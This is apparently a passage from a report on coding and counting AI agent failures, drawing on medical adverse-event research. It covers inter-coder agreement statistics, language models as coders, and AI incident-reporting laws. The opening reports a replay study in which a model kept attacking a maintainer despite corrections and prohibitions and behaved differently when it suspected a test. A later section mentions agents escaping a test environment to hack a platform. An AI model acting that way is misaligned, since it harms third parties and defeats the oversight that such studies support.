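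By the reasoning above, AISI could have prevented the attack by cutting off internet access, and AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. The replay, which AISI published that October, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, summarised the run until just before the malicious submission, edited the summary, and let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. They made up to 16 edits indicating, for instance, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

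A reviewer would probably have guessed, wrongly, that telling the model the truth would be enough to prevent the attack. Questioning the model would also have misled the reviewer, because Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway when it resumed the task. The explicit prohibition worked much better, but with only 25 runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's operator, not from a summary of earlier work, so a prohibition from one of them might work better.

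A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all, but it also showed more awareness that its alignment might be under test, so they couldn't tell whether it held back because it was better behaved or because it was more suspicious. Suspicion can also bias the result the other way, since a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely.

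Replays without the safeguard partly check for this. If the agent still fails in 20 of 50 replays, suspicion of a test hasn't stopped it from failing. But the safeguard itself can make the agent suspect a test, as when a warning about a live database appears just before the agent would have deleted it. The engineers might then conclude that the warning prevented failures when the agent was behaving well only because it suspected a test.

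## Why do coders disagree, and what brings them closer?

Suppose a travel company's AI agent books a customer a non-refundable flight on the wrong day, and two people code her complaint. They could disagree for several reasons, which need different remedies.

| Source of disagreement | In this case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Thin report | The complaint doesn't mention whether she approved the date, and each coder assumes something different | The agent's log, or an "unknown" code |
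| Vague definition | The codebook calls a loss "serious" without giving an amount | A threshold in dollars |
| Borderline case | She asked for "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates | A written ruling that later coders can follow |
| Coder's background | An engineer notices the missing confirmation step, and a sales manager notices the unclear request | Joint training |
| Whether there was a failure | One coder thinks she changed her mind after booking | A rule for what counts as an event |

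Training won't recover a fact that nobody wrote down, and a longer report won't settle what "serious" means.

Disagreements often have more than one source. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to recode reports to the FDA about AI-enabled medical devices. Manufacturers had coded many reports about one ultrasound system as "poor quality image", while the model tended to choose "defective component". Some of these reports mentioned only a faulty probe, and others also described the bad image it produced. Fuller reports would have helped, and so would a rule on whether to code the fault or its visible effect.

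Coders' backgrounds can affect their judgements even when they read the same records. *Health Care Quality* summarises a study in which nurses and physicians had only fair to moderate agreement about whether patients had complications, and agreement barely better than chance about the quality of care. *Peer review of the quality of care* attributes some of the poor reliability of such judgements to reviewers' professional training and some to individual reviewers' habits. A company can check for differences between its coders by assigning agent failures to them at random. If one coder then calls 80% of them preventable and another 50%, the difference probably comes from the coders.

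### Did anything happen at all?

Coders have to notice an event before they can disagree about how to code it. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga et al., 2013), a physician and a pharmacist searched the records of 250 patients in three Dutch hospitals and found 118 adverse drug events. A year later they reviewed 25 of the patients again. They found 32 of the 34 events they had first identified in those patients and added two new ones, for a kappa of 0.74.

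A second physician and pharmacist, also senior and trained in the same method, reviewed almost the same 25 patients. They found 36 events and the first pair had found 37, but only 29 events were found by both pairs, and kappa was 0.24. A hospital that used the same pair every year could track its own trend fairly well, but a new pair would identify many different events.

Kappa is an awkward measure of this kind of search because nobody can list the events that both pairs missed. The published percentages imply that the calculation included six cases in which both pairs found nothing. Adding 24 more such cases would have raised kappa to 0.59 without changing how often the pairs agreed on the events that at least one of them found. They agreed on 29 of those 44 events, which is a more informative figure to report.

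Warning signs can make a search more consistent. The Dutch reviewers had a list of "triggers", such as abnormal laboratory results, that might point to an adverse drug event. The two pairs of reviewers agreed on nine of the 11 events linked to a trigger and on 20 of the other 33. But triggers led to only 43 of the 118 events in the full study, so a search limited to triggers would have missed most of the harm. Reviewers also overlook triggers. Two reviewers testing a German trigger tool for children's hospitals recorded averages of 1.7 and 2.4 triggers per patient, and only 60% of the triggers they reported were the same.

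For agents, triggers might include deletions, payments and user requests to undo something. Software can search logs for these more reliably than people can, but coders would still need to agree on where one event ends and the next begins. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with whether to count a recurring failure once or many times. If an agent emails the wrong customers on three consecutive mornings, one coder may record one event and another three.

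### Agreement on severity and preventability

Coders may agree that an event happened but disagree about how to classify it. In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events* (Kunac, Reith and colleagues, 2006), three health professionals independently reviewed suspected events in hospitalised children. They agreed well on whether a child had suffered an adverse drug event (kappa 0.73) but poorly on whether an error was a *potential* adverse drug event (kappa 0.20). An injury often leaves evidence in the notes, but coders have to imagine the harm an error might have done.

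The Japan Adverse Drug Events (JADE) study found a very different pattern of agreement. Six doctors reviewed the records of 448 admissions for its psychiatric part, reported in *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* (Ayani, Sakuma and colleagues, 2016). The table gives kappa for each judgement.

| Coders | Was there an adverse drug event? | Severity | Preventability |
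|---|---|---|---|
| Kunac and colleagues: three reviewers | 0.73 | 0.06 to 0.34 with seven levels, 0.50 with two | 0.37 |
| Klopotowska and colleagues: same pair a year later | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Klopotowska and colleagues: two different pairs | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Ayani and colleagues: JADE reviewers | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The JADE reviewers agreed almost perfectly on preventability and only moderately on severity, while the two Dutch pairs did the reverse. The amount of guidance the reviewers had explains this better than the number of severity levels, because both teams calculated kappa for just two broad groups. The Dutch pairs used a US National Cancer Institute scale that defines its levels separately for different kinds of event. JADE's scale had four levels with a few examples of each. A fall in blood pressure was "serious" and drowsiness was "significant", so a coder might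 hesitate over a patient made drowsy by a slight drop in blood pressure.

JADE's preventability question was easier than it sounds, because two reviewers had in effect answered it once they agreed that there had been a medication error. The definition also covered harm that staff could have reduced by other means, but the 166 events coded as preventable were exactly the 166 in which an error had caused harm. The kappa of 0.95 therefore shows that the reviewers applied a rule consistently, not that they could tell which injuries a hospital could realistically have avoided.

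The Dutch study also linked preventability to error, so that link alone isn't enough to secure close agreement. But its reviewers also counted cases where patients didn't receive a medicine they should have, which made up 19 of the 83 preventable events. Deciding that an elderly patient with several illnesses needed another drug takes more judgement than spotting a wrong dose. In addition, all of JADE's reviewers had classified such events in earlier research. The Dutch figure of 0.38 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.71.

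### What brings coders closer

**Training against a reference coder.** In the Australian children's hospital trial, Westbrook and colleagues had three pharmacists classify the same patient records and discuss their differences. After training, the researchers tested how well the others agreed with the most experienced pharmacist, who served as the reference. Nobody began collecting data independently until every kappa for error type was at least 0.77. In a second test a year later, the lowest was 0.95.

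There was no untrained group for comparison, so the improvement could be due to practice as well as training. Still, the procedure takes little effort, and the second test would have shown whether the coders were agreeing less over time. A company should repeat the test whenever it hires a coder or changes the codebook.

The evidence that decision trees improve agreement is mixed. Kunac and colleagues used one to judge preventability and reached agreement of only 0.37. A flow chart made no difference to agreement on the NCC MERP index, but the Liverpool flow chart for avoidability produced much higher agreement in Qatar than in Liverpool.

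The Liverpool results also show why it helps to publish a kappa for each pair of coders. Bracken and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.31 for the six reviewers, but three of them agreed fairly well with one another (0.49 to 0.75). Every pair that included either of two other reviewers scored 0.34 or less. Those two may have misread the flow chart, or they may have been right and the others wrong. Either way, the next step is to ask them how they used it, which is quicker than redesigning the whole form.

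Merging categories can raise agreement between coders, though the gain is sometimes small. Reducing seven levels of seriousness to two raised kappa to 0.50 in the study of children, and merging NCC MERP categories raised it from 0.61 to 0.74. For the root causes of hospital incidents, *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites a kappa of 0.63 for detailed categories and 0.70 for the main ones. Analysts can merge categories after coding but can't split them without rereading the reports, so it makes sense to keep reasonably detailed codes on the form and publish totals only for groups that coders can distinguish.

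**Boundary examples.** The JADE definitions include two examples whose reasoning a coder can apply to drugs that the codebook doesn't mention. If a nurse gives a sleeping pill several hours early and nothing happens, the error is a potential adverse drug event, because the pill could have made the patient drowsy at once. If the nurse gives a dementia drug early, it is only a medication error, because such drugs rarely have immediate side effects.

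Examples can reduce agreement if nobody has settled how they should be coded. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) tested several sets of instructions for a model that sorts Swedish incident reports. The model matched the human codes about 50% of the time when it learned from existing examples, about 67% when it relied on its own knowledge, and about 75% when it was given explicit rules. More than 500 people had classified the original reports, and their labels were inconsistent. A codebook for agent failures should therefore include only examples whose codes its maintainers have discussed and decided.

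Coders also need categories they can observe. In *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education*, two nursing experts classified 196 short utterances. Their agreement ranged from 57.6% to 85.7% by category. It was highest when the category described a clear behaviour and lower when they had to infer something. "The agent sent a payment without asking" should therefore be easier to code than "the agent showed poor judgement".

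**Double coding and adjudication.** A second coder catches events that the first one misses. Of the 118 events in the Dutch study, the physician and the pharmacist both found 58, only the physician found 32, and only the pharmacist found 28. Either one working alone would have missed about a quarter.

Double coding every report takes a lot of work, so researchers often double code only a sample. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, a second researcher coded 20% of 1,000 medication reports, and the two coders' joint decisions guided the first coder's later work. Disagreements are most useful when they lead to a new rule, because coders who only settle the case at hand may disagree again on the next similar one.

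Discussion can also make coding seem more reliable than it is. Klopotowska and colleagues cite evidence that it improves agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs. Two people who talk through every case develop shared habits that others can't learn unless the pair writes them down. A company should keep each coder's original answer as well as the adjudicated one, and occasionally have people who took no part in the discussion code the same events.

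### Why published kappas are often too high

Kappa tends to be higher when coders have already reconciled their differences, as in Paul and Nandy's study of production incidents, or have written the categories together, as Wang and colleagues did for their failure modes.

Easy or selected cases have the same effect. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 50 AI failures into six classes and reports a kappa of 1.00, based on 20 cases that Bajaj and an engineer at Meta classified separately. The engineer hadn't seen Bajaj's labels but, as Bajaj discloses, had written an earlier paper on similar failures. The 20 cases covered only five of the six classes, and in at least one ambiguous case, both coders relied on a cause that the source material had already named. The sample is also small enough that the coders' true rate of disagreement could be as high as one case in six.

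Some kappas exclude the hardest disagreements. The two Dutch pairs reached a kappa of 0.85 for severity, but only on events that both pairs had found. If one pair found a serious injury and the other found nothing, that case lowered the kappa for detection but not for severity.

### When nearly every event gets the same code

Kappa can also be low when coders agree on most cases. Suppose two coders judge whether 100 agent failures were preventable. Both answer "yes" for 90 and "no" for two. Of the other eight, coder A alone answers "yes" for four and coder B alone for four. The coders agree on 92% of the failures, but kappa is only about 0.29 because both answer "yes" so often that they would be expected to agree on about 89% by chance.

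Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 items and agree on 92. If each answers "yes" 94 times, chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If they instead both answer "yes" for 46 items and "no" for 46, and each answers "yes" for four of the eight items they disagree on, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.84.

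In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), trained GPs looked for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical records. They agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Reviewers found harm in only about 3.5% of the records in the study, so most of the agreement was that no harm had occurred.

Such a kappa reflects real disagreement about the "no" answers. In the example with 100 failures, at least one coder answered "no" for ten events, but both did so for only two of them. The coding would therefore be a poor basis for studying failures that nobody could have prevented. The clearest solution is to publish the full two-by-two table, or at least to report agreement separately for "yes" and "no". In this example, agreement is 96% for "yes" (2 × 90 out of 188 "yes" answers) and 33% for "no" (2 × 2 out of 12).

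### Ordered codes and multiple codes

For ordered codes such as severity grades, researchers can use weighted kappa, as in the comparison of potassium errors:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance expected by chance)

Suppose two coders grade 100 events as minor, moderate or severe. Each grades 40 events as minor, 40 as moderate and 20 as severe, and they agree on 70 events. Neighbouring grades are one step apart, and minor and severe are two steps apart. By chance alone, their grades would differ by an average of 0.80 steps.

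| | All 30 disagreements are between neighbouring grades | All 30 are between minor and severe |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed distance | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The coders in the right-hand column disagree by much larger distances, but ordinary kappa doesn't show this because it treats all disagreements as equal. Weighted kappa takes distance into account, but its value depends on the weights. Some researchers square the distances, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, so papers should report the weights they used.

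Krippendorff's alpha generalizes this idea. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, even if some skipped some events, and researchers can choose a distance measure that suits the data.

Coders may select several contributing factors for one incident, so they can agree in part. Suppose one coder selects "excessive permission" and "no confirmation step", and another selects both of those plus "unclear instruction". They share two of the three codes used, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.67. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses this index to compare people and a language model on 300 records of responses to AI incidents. The index does not correct for chance, so two coders who select "excessive permission" for every incident will overlap a good deal even if they never read the reports. Krippendorff's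 alpha does correct for chance, and it can use one minus the Jaccard index as the distance between two coders' selections.

Alpha doesn't solve the problem of rare codes, and it doesn't replace a separate kappa for each factor.

### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of reports, which few organisations could pay people to do. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reports that its automated coder agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It hasn't yet published the supporting article, and it warns that misclassifications probably remain.

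Even if the statement is right, the comparison favours the model. A consensus smooths out individual experts' quirks, so another competent expert would probably also agree with it more than with a single colleague. It would be fairer to compare the consensus with both the model and an expert who had no part in forming it.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested a different system in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Two of the paper's co-authors are from the MIT group that hosts the tracker. A small Claude model and several people answered precise questions about incidents, such as whether a self-driving vehicle had injured someone or damaged property.

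| | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Self-driving vehicles: right kind of harmful event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: right kind of harmful event | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model agreed with people on the overall decision better than people agreed with one another. But it was much worse than people at identifying the harmful event in the vehicle cases, which the overall figure doesn't show. Mengesha and colleagues call the test, which had only three or four human raters per question, a "sanity-check". One perfect kappa between the model and a person may have occurred because that person had seen the model's labels.

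Results on medical reports also vary by field. In the Swedish study, Krifors and colleagues compared OpenAI's o4-mini with two pharmacists on 200 new reports. The model agreed with the pharmacists in 96% of cases on whether a report concerned a medication error, and in 76.5% on which of eight categories it belonged to. Krifors and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 reports concerned medication errors, so readers can't calculate kappa for the 96%.

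That omission matters because percentage agreement can be high even when kappa is very low. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, two models matched human codes for patient harm about 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16 to 0.18. The models did better on the broad subject of a complaint, with kappas of about 0.62.

Models can also improve on the codes already in a database. Li, He and colleagues had four people compare the codes for a sample of about 90 medical device reports that GPT-4.1 and the manufacturers had coded differently. When the reviewers had a preference, they chose the model's code 88% of the time for the type of event and 74% for the device problem. But this test can't detect mistakes that the model and the manufacturer both made.

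All of these models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, which would probably score higher. But even a newer model's score means little if the human codes it is compared with are unreliable.

### Consistency and correctness

A model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Krifors and colleagues ran their classifier three times on each report and used a second prompt to check each result, which produced six answers. They suggest trusting the result if at least five agree and sending the other reports to a person. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous reports, but it can miss repeated errors. In one case, the model didn't count chlorhexidine, a disinfectant, as a medicine, although the pharmacists did. A model that makes this mistake may well repeat it in all six answers. The paper doesn't report how often unanimous answers were correct.

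Using two models helps less if they come from the same company. In the nursing study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.74, close to the 0.77 between the two human experts. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who learned their jobs separately.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a vote by three models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, on how to classify 6,639 incidents. The researchers marked incidents as less certain when the models disagreed. They also let the models answer "out of scope", so that the models didn't have to classify an incident such as a biased hiring tool as a security flaw. Models from different companies can still make the same mistake, so people should check some of the unanimous codes too.

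Quotations make that check faster. The codebook released with *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also serves as a prompt, and it requires a word-for-word quotation from the source for every label. A person can then see within seconds whether the quotation supports the label, and other researchers can rerun the coding with a newer model. Agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right, so companies with agent logs can also include test cases whose cause engineers have already established by replaying the event.

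### A model coding failures of its own family

Anthropic might use Claude to code the failures of agents that run on Claude, and OpenAI might do the same with its GPT models. This calls for caution because models often judge their own output too generously.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models decide whether answers met yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed work as to pass failed work from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and a few models showed no bias. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, because it compares two small error rates and 97% of the model's verdicts were correct. On a separate instruction-following test, a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

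Deleting the model's name from a log won't do much to reduce a model's bias towards its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) hid which model had written each medical answer, and this removed only about 8% of the bias. Models seem to favour text that resembles their own, even when they aren't told who wrote it. The bias can extend to related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not.

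These researchers tested models on grading answers rather than coding incidents. A Claude model might be fair about whether a Claude agent deleted a database, since the log shows the command. The risk of bias is greater for codes that require judgement, such as whether the agent or the tool provider was responsible.

A company could test whether models are lenient towards their own family by having people, a Claude model and a GPT model all code the same failures, half from Claude agents and half from GPT agents. Suppose people hold the agent responsible for 60% of the failures in each half. If the Claude model does so for 60% of the GPT failures but only 45% of the Claude failures, it is probably being lenient towards Claude agents. The coders all need to code the same failures because Claude and GPT agents may actually fail in different ways.

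## What can the totals show?

When Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio introduced a safety programme, its recorded rate of harmful drug events rose by more than 65%. McClead, Catt and colleagues (2014), in *An Internal Quality Improvement Collaborative Significantly Reduces Hospital-Wide Medication Error*, attribute the rise to staff reporting more errors. The rate later fell from 0.17 events per 1,000 doses in early 2010 to 0.04 in mid-2013, which they attribute to safer care.

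Even if the rise reflects more reporting, the fall may not reflect safer care, because staff may have grown tired of filling in forms. The hospital also searched for warning signs and checked when doctors gave drugs that reverse an overdose, which partly addresses this concern because neither method depends on voluntary reports. But the headline rate combines all these sources, and the study had no comparison hospital. The hospital also counted category D of the NCC MERP index as harmful, although the index classes D as error without harm. Another hospital that started counting at E would look safer with the same patients.

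NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) reports that acute hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days in the first three months of 2026. Care in one trust probably isn't 14 times as dangerous as in another. NHS England similarly warns that a low rate may mean under-recording and a high one a more open culture, and that the yearly rise in records probably reflects better recording. A company that adds a "report a problem" button to its agent should expect the same kind of rise.

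### How much goes unreported

Measuring how many errors staff fail to report requires an independent search for errors. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals and found 11,302 prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports for 36 of them, or 3.2 per 1,000. The researchers also watched staff give 5,137 doses and saw 2,883 errors, 144 of which they linked to actual harm. Staff had reported none of these errors.

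If staff at these hospitals had reported twice as many prescribing errors, the totals would have doubled with no change in safety, and more than 99% of the errors would still have gone unreported.

Some errors go unreported because nobody notices them. Staff noticed 580 of the 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors and reported 25, about one in 23 of those they noticed. Li and colleagues stress the failure to notice errors, but in this group staff were less likely to report an error they had noticed than to notice one in the first place. For the 40 prescribing errors linked to actual harm, the reverse was true: staff noticed only seven but reported four of them.

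Reporting also distorts the mix of events. Harmful errors made up four of the 36 reports (11%), but only 40 of the 11,302 errors found in the audit (less than 1%). The researchers may have missed some harm, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

An earlier study of two Australian hospitals, summarised in Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, found no relationship between the number of reported incidents and the actual error rate.

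Hospitals catch more harm when they look for it in several ways. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the US health department's inspector general, checked whether hospitals' reporting and other surveillance systems had caught known cases of harm to Medicare patients. It found that staff often hadn't considered the missed events to be harm, because their hospital defined it narrowly. TechTarget puts the share missed at 49% and calls this an improvement on the 86% in a 2012 report. Part of the improvement may come from a change in method, since the 2012 review looked only at incident reporting systems.

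### The case against counting

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), the British psychologist Carl Macrae argues that hospitals have misunderstood what reports are for. He says health care copied aviation's reporting forms without its investigators, and hospitals then measured success by the number of forms. If reports of a problem decline, the hospital may have fixed it or staff may have become used to it, and the totals can't show which. Macrae sees a report as a prompt for an investigation, so he thinks it needs little detail and a simple set of categories. He even welcomes biased reporting. When airlines draw attention to a hazard, people notice and report it more often, which helps investigators even though it makes the statistics less reliable.

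Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian patient-safety researcher, went further in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011): "None of the data from incident reporting as an aggregate is useful." He estimated that reports capture about 5% of the events they should. He said hospitals spend money on web forms and pie charts while weeks pass and the people who could explain an event forget it. He would prefer something like a hotline, with a team that begins work within 48 hours.

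Both are right about rates, but Shojania's examples allow for some counting. In the same interview he said that hospitals should look for patterns across reports, because otherwise nobody would notice a hidden, recurring problem. He also wanted hospitals to pool reports about equipment. If one model of infusion pump causes trouble in many hospitals, they need to know that before they can press the manufacturer to redesign it.

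AI agents resemble the pump because thousands of companies may use the same model. Each company may see one strange purchase and dismiss it, and an investigation at any one company would probably not reveal the pattern.

### Finding patterns without a denominator

Drug regulators have looked for patterns of this kind for years without knowing how many people take each drug. *A pharmacovigilance approach for assessing the occurrence of suicide-related events* explains that, without that number, it is impossible to calculate from Japan's database how often these events occur among patients on epilepsy drugs. Analysts instead check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs.

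The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a shared database holds 10,000 reports of agent failures.

| | Unauthorised purchase | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 24 | 376 | 400 |
| All other agents | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |

PRR = (24 / 400) / (192 / 9,600) = 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.0

Unauthorised purchases make up 6% of the reports about Agent X and 2% of the reports about other agents, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* treats a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, the lower end of the interval is above 1, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would give. Here it is about 29, so the result for Agent X meets all four conditions.

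The PRR doesn't depend on how popular Agent X is. If Agent X had ten times as many users, or users who complained ten times as often about everything, both its purchase reports and its other reports would rise tenfold, so the PRR would stay at 3.0.

The PRR can still mislead. If a newspaper writes about Agent X buying eggs, people may report its purchases and ignore its other faults. A shopping agent will also have a high PRR for purchases because its job is to shop, so it is better to compare it with other shopping agents. An unrelated fault can also hide a signal. Suppose a bug in Agent X's file handling adds 800 reports of lost files. Its 24 purchases are now 2% of 1,200 reports, and the PRR drops to 1.0, although it buys things without permission as often as before.

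For these reasons, *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* treats such ratios as a source of hypotheses, not as measures of risk or causation. This use largely meets Macrae's objection, because investigators use the count to decide where to start.

### When coders misjudge a rare category

Even a complete set of reports can give an inaccurate total for a rare category. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent failures, of which 20 are truly severe. Its coders catch 80% of the severe ones and wrongly mark 5% of the others as severe.

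| | Truly severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded severe | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Coded not severe | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The coders classify 94.7% of the failures correctly, yet they report 65 as severe when only 20 are, and 49 of those 65 reports are false. False reports outnumber true ones because the small error rate applies to the 980 failures that are not severe, while the high success rate applies to only 20. If 500 of the 1,000 failures were severe, the same coders would report 425 as severe, and only 25 of those reports would be false.

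Coding errors also distort trends. If the number of severe failures doubled from 20 to 40, the coders would report 32 real ones and 48 false ones. The published total would rise from 65 to 80, an increase of 23%.

Epidemiologists have a correction for this, which they use when a screening test makes mistakes:

true number = (number coded severe − false-positive rate × all events) / (share of severe events caught − false-positive rate)

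If none of the 1,000 events were severe, the coders would still mark 5% of them, or 50, as severe. Each truly severe event has an 80% chance of a "severe" code instead of 5%, so it adds 0.75 to the expected total. The coders reported 65 severe events, 15 more than 50, so the estimated number of truly severe events is 15 / 0.75 = 20.

To use the formula, the company must know both error rates for its own coders and kind of events. To measure them, it has to compare the coders' codes with a trustworthy answer, such as a panel's decision after a full investigation. A kappa between two coders can't supply these rates, because both coders may make the same mistake.

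The correction is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate. With the same 65 reported events, a rate of 4% gives an estimate of 33 severe failures, a rate of 6% gives about seven, and a rate of 7% gives a negative number. To estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point, the company would need to check about 1,800 events known not to be severe, which is more than it has.

When the category is this rare, it seems better to have someone reread all 65 events that the coders marked as severe than to use the formula, which corrects the total without showing which events belong in it. Rereading would remove the 49 false ones and leave 16 that the company could study individually. The four severe failures among the other 935 events would remain hard to find, though a search for large losses or deletions might turn up some.

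### Why the registry's 24% is not a risk

The Agent Incident Registry is a good test of what public totals can support because its makers tried to disprove their own result. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. If the records were independent draws, the 95% interval would be 20% to 29%.

The records aren't independent, because many come from the same source. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the sample 10,000 times, keeping records from the same source together. The interval for the share of records involving realised harm widened to between 15% and 38%. The largest source, an independent security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of them involved realised harm. The share is 31% without that site and 40% without the ten largest sources.

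The share depends on how events became public, a more basic problem that neither interval accounts for. The counts below come from the registry's breakdown of the 336 records.

| How the event came to light | Records | Harm realised |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability or threat | 164 | 2 |
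| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Researchers usually publish a weakness before it has harmed anyone, while a failure with no attacker rarely makes the news unless it has done damage. If researchers had published nothing, 83% of the records would have involved harm. If they had published twice as much with the same results, the share would have been about 15%, even though agents would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

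The same problem affects the registry's apparent evidence that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. Harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 8% of those about copilots that need approval, compared with 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

| Autonomy | All records | Attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker | Harm among those | Harm among all records |
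|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 6 | 8% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 30 | 54% |

Most of the difference comes from the third column. Only seven of the 83 assistant records describe an attack in the wild or a failure with no attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among these records, harm is common at every level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of disclosure types, using their full catalogue of 487 records, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They don't treat these as corrected estimates because the copilot group has so few field events.

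More autonomous agents may well be riskier, but the registry can't show this because it doesn't count the autonomous agents that ran all year without trouble.

### What the law puts on file

Totals compiled under reporting laws leave out still more events. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, HHS OIG's companion to *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, looked at 94 harm events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them externally, and hospitals reported five. Since hospitals capture only about half of harm events, a rough estimate from this small sample is that three in every 100 would reach an outside authority.

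The table lists the main laws on reporting AI incidents as of the end of November 2026, based on Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
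| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force; first investigation open |

California's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The deletion of PocketOS's database and the false murder tip do not appear to qualify.

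California's totals can leave out serious incidents. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the threshold. California could therefore publish a total of zero for a year in which agents broke into several companies.

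The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. If companies read the definition differently, the EU's total will depend partly on how cautious their legal departments are.

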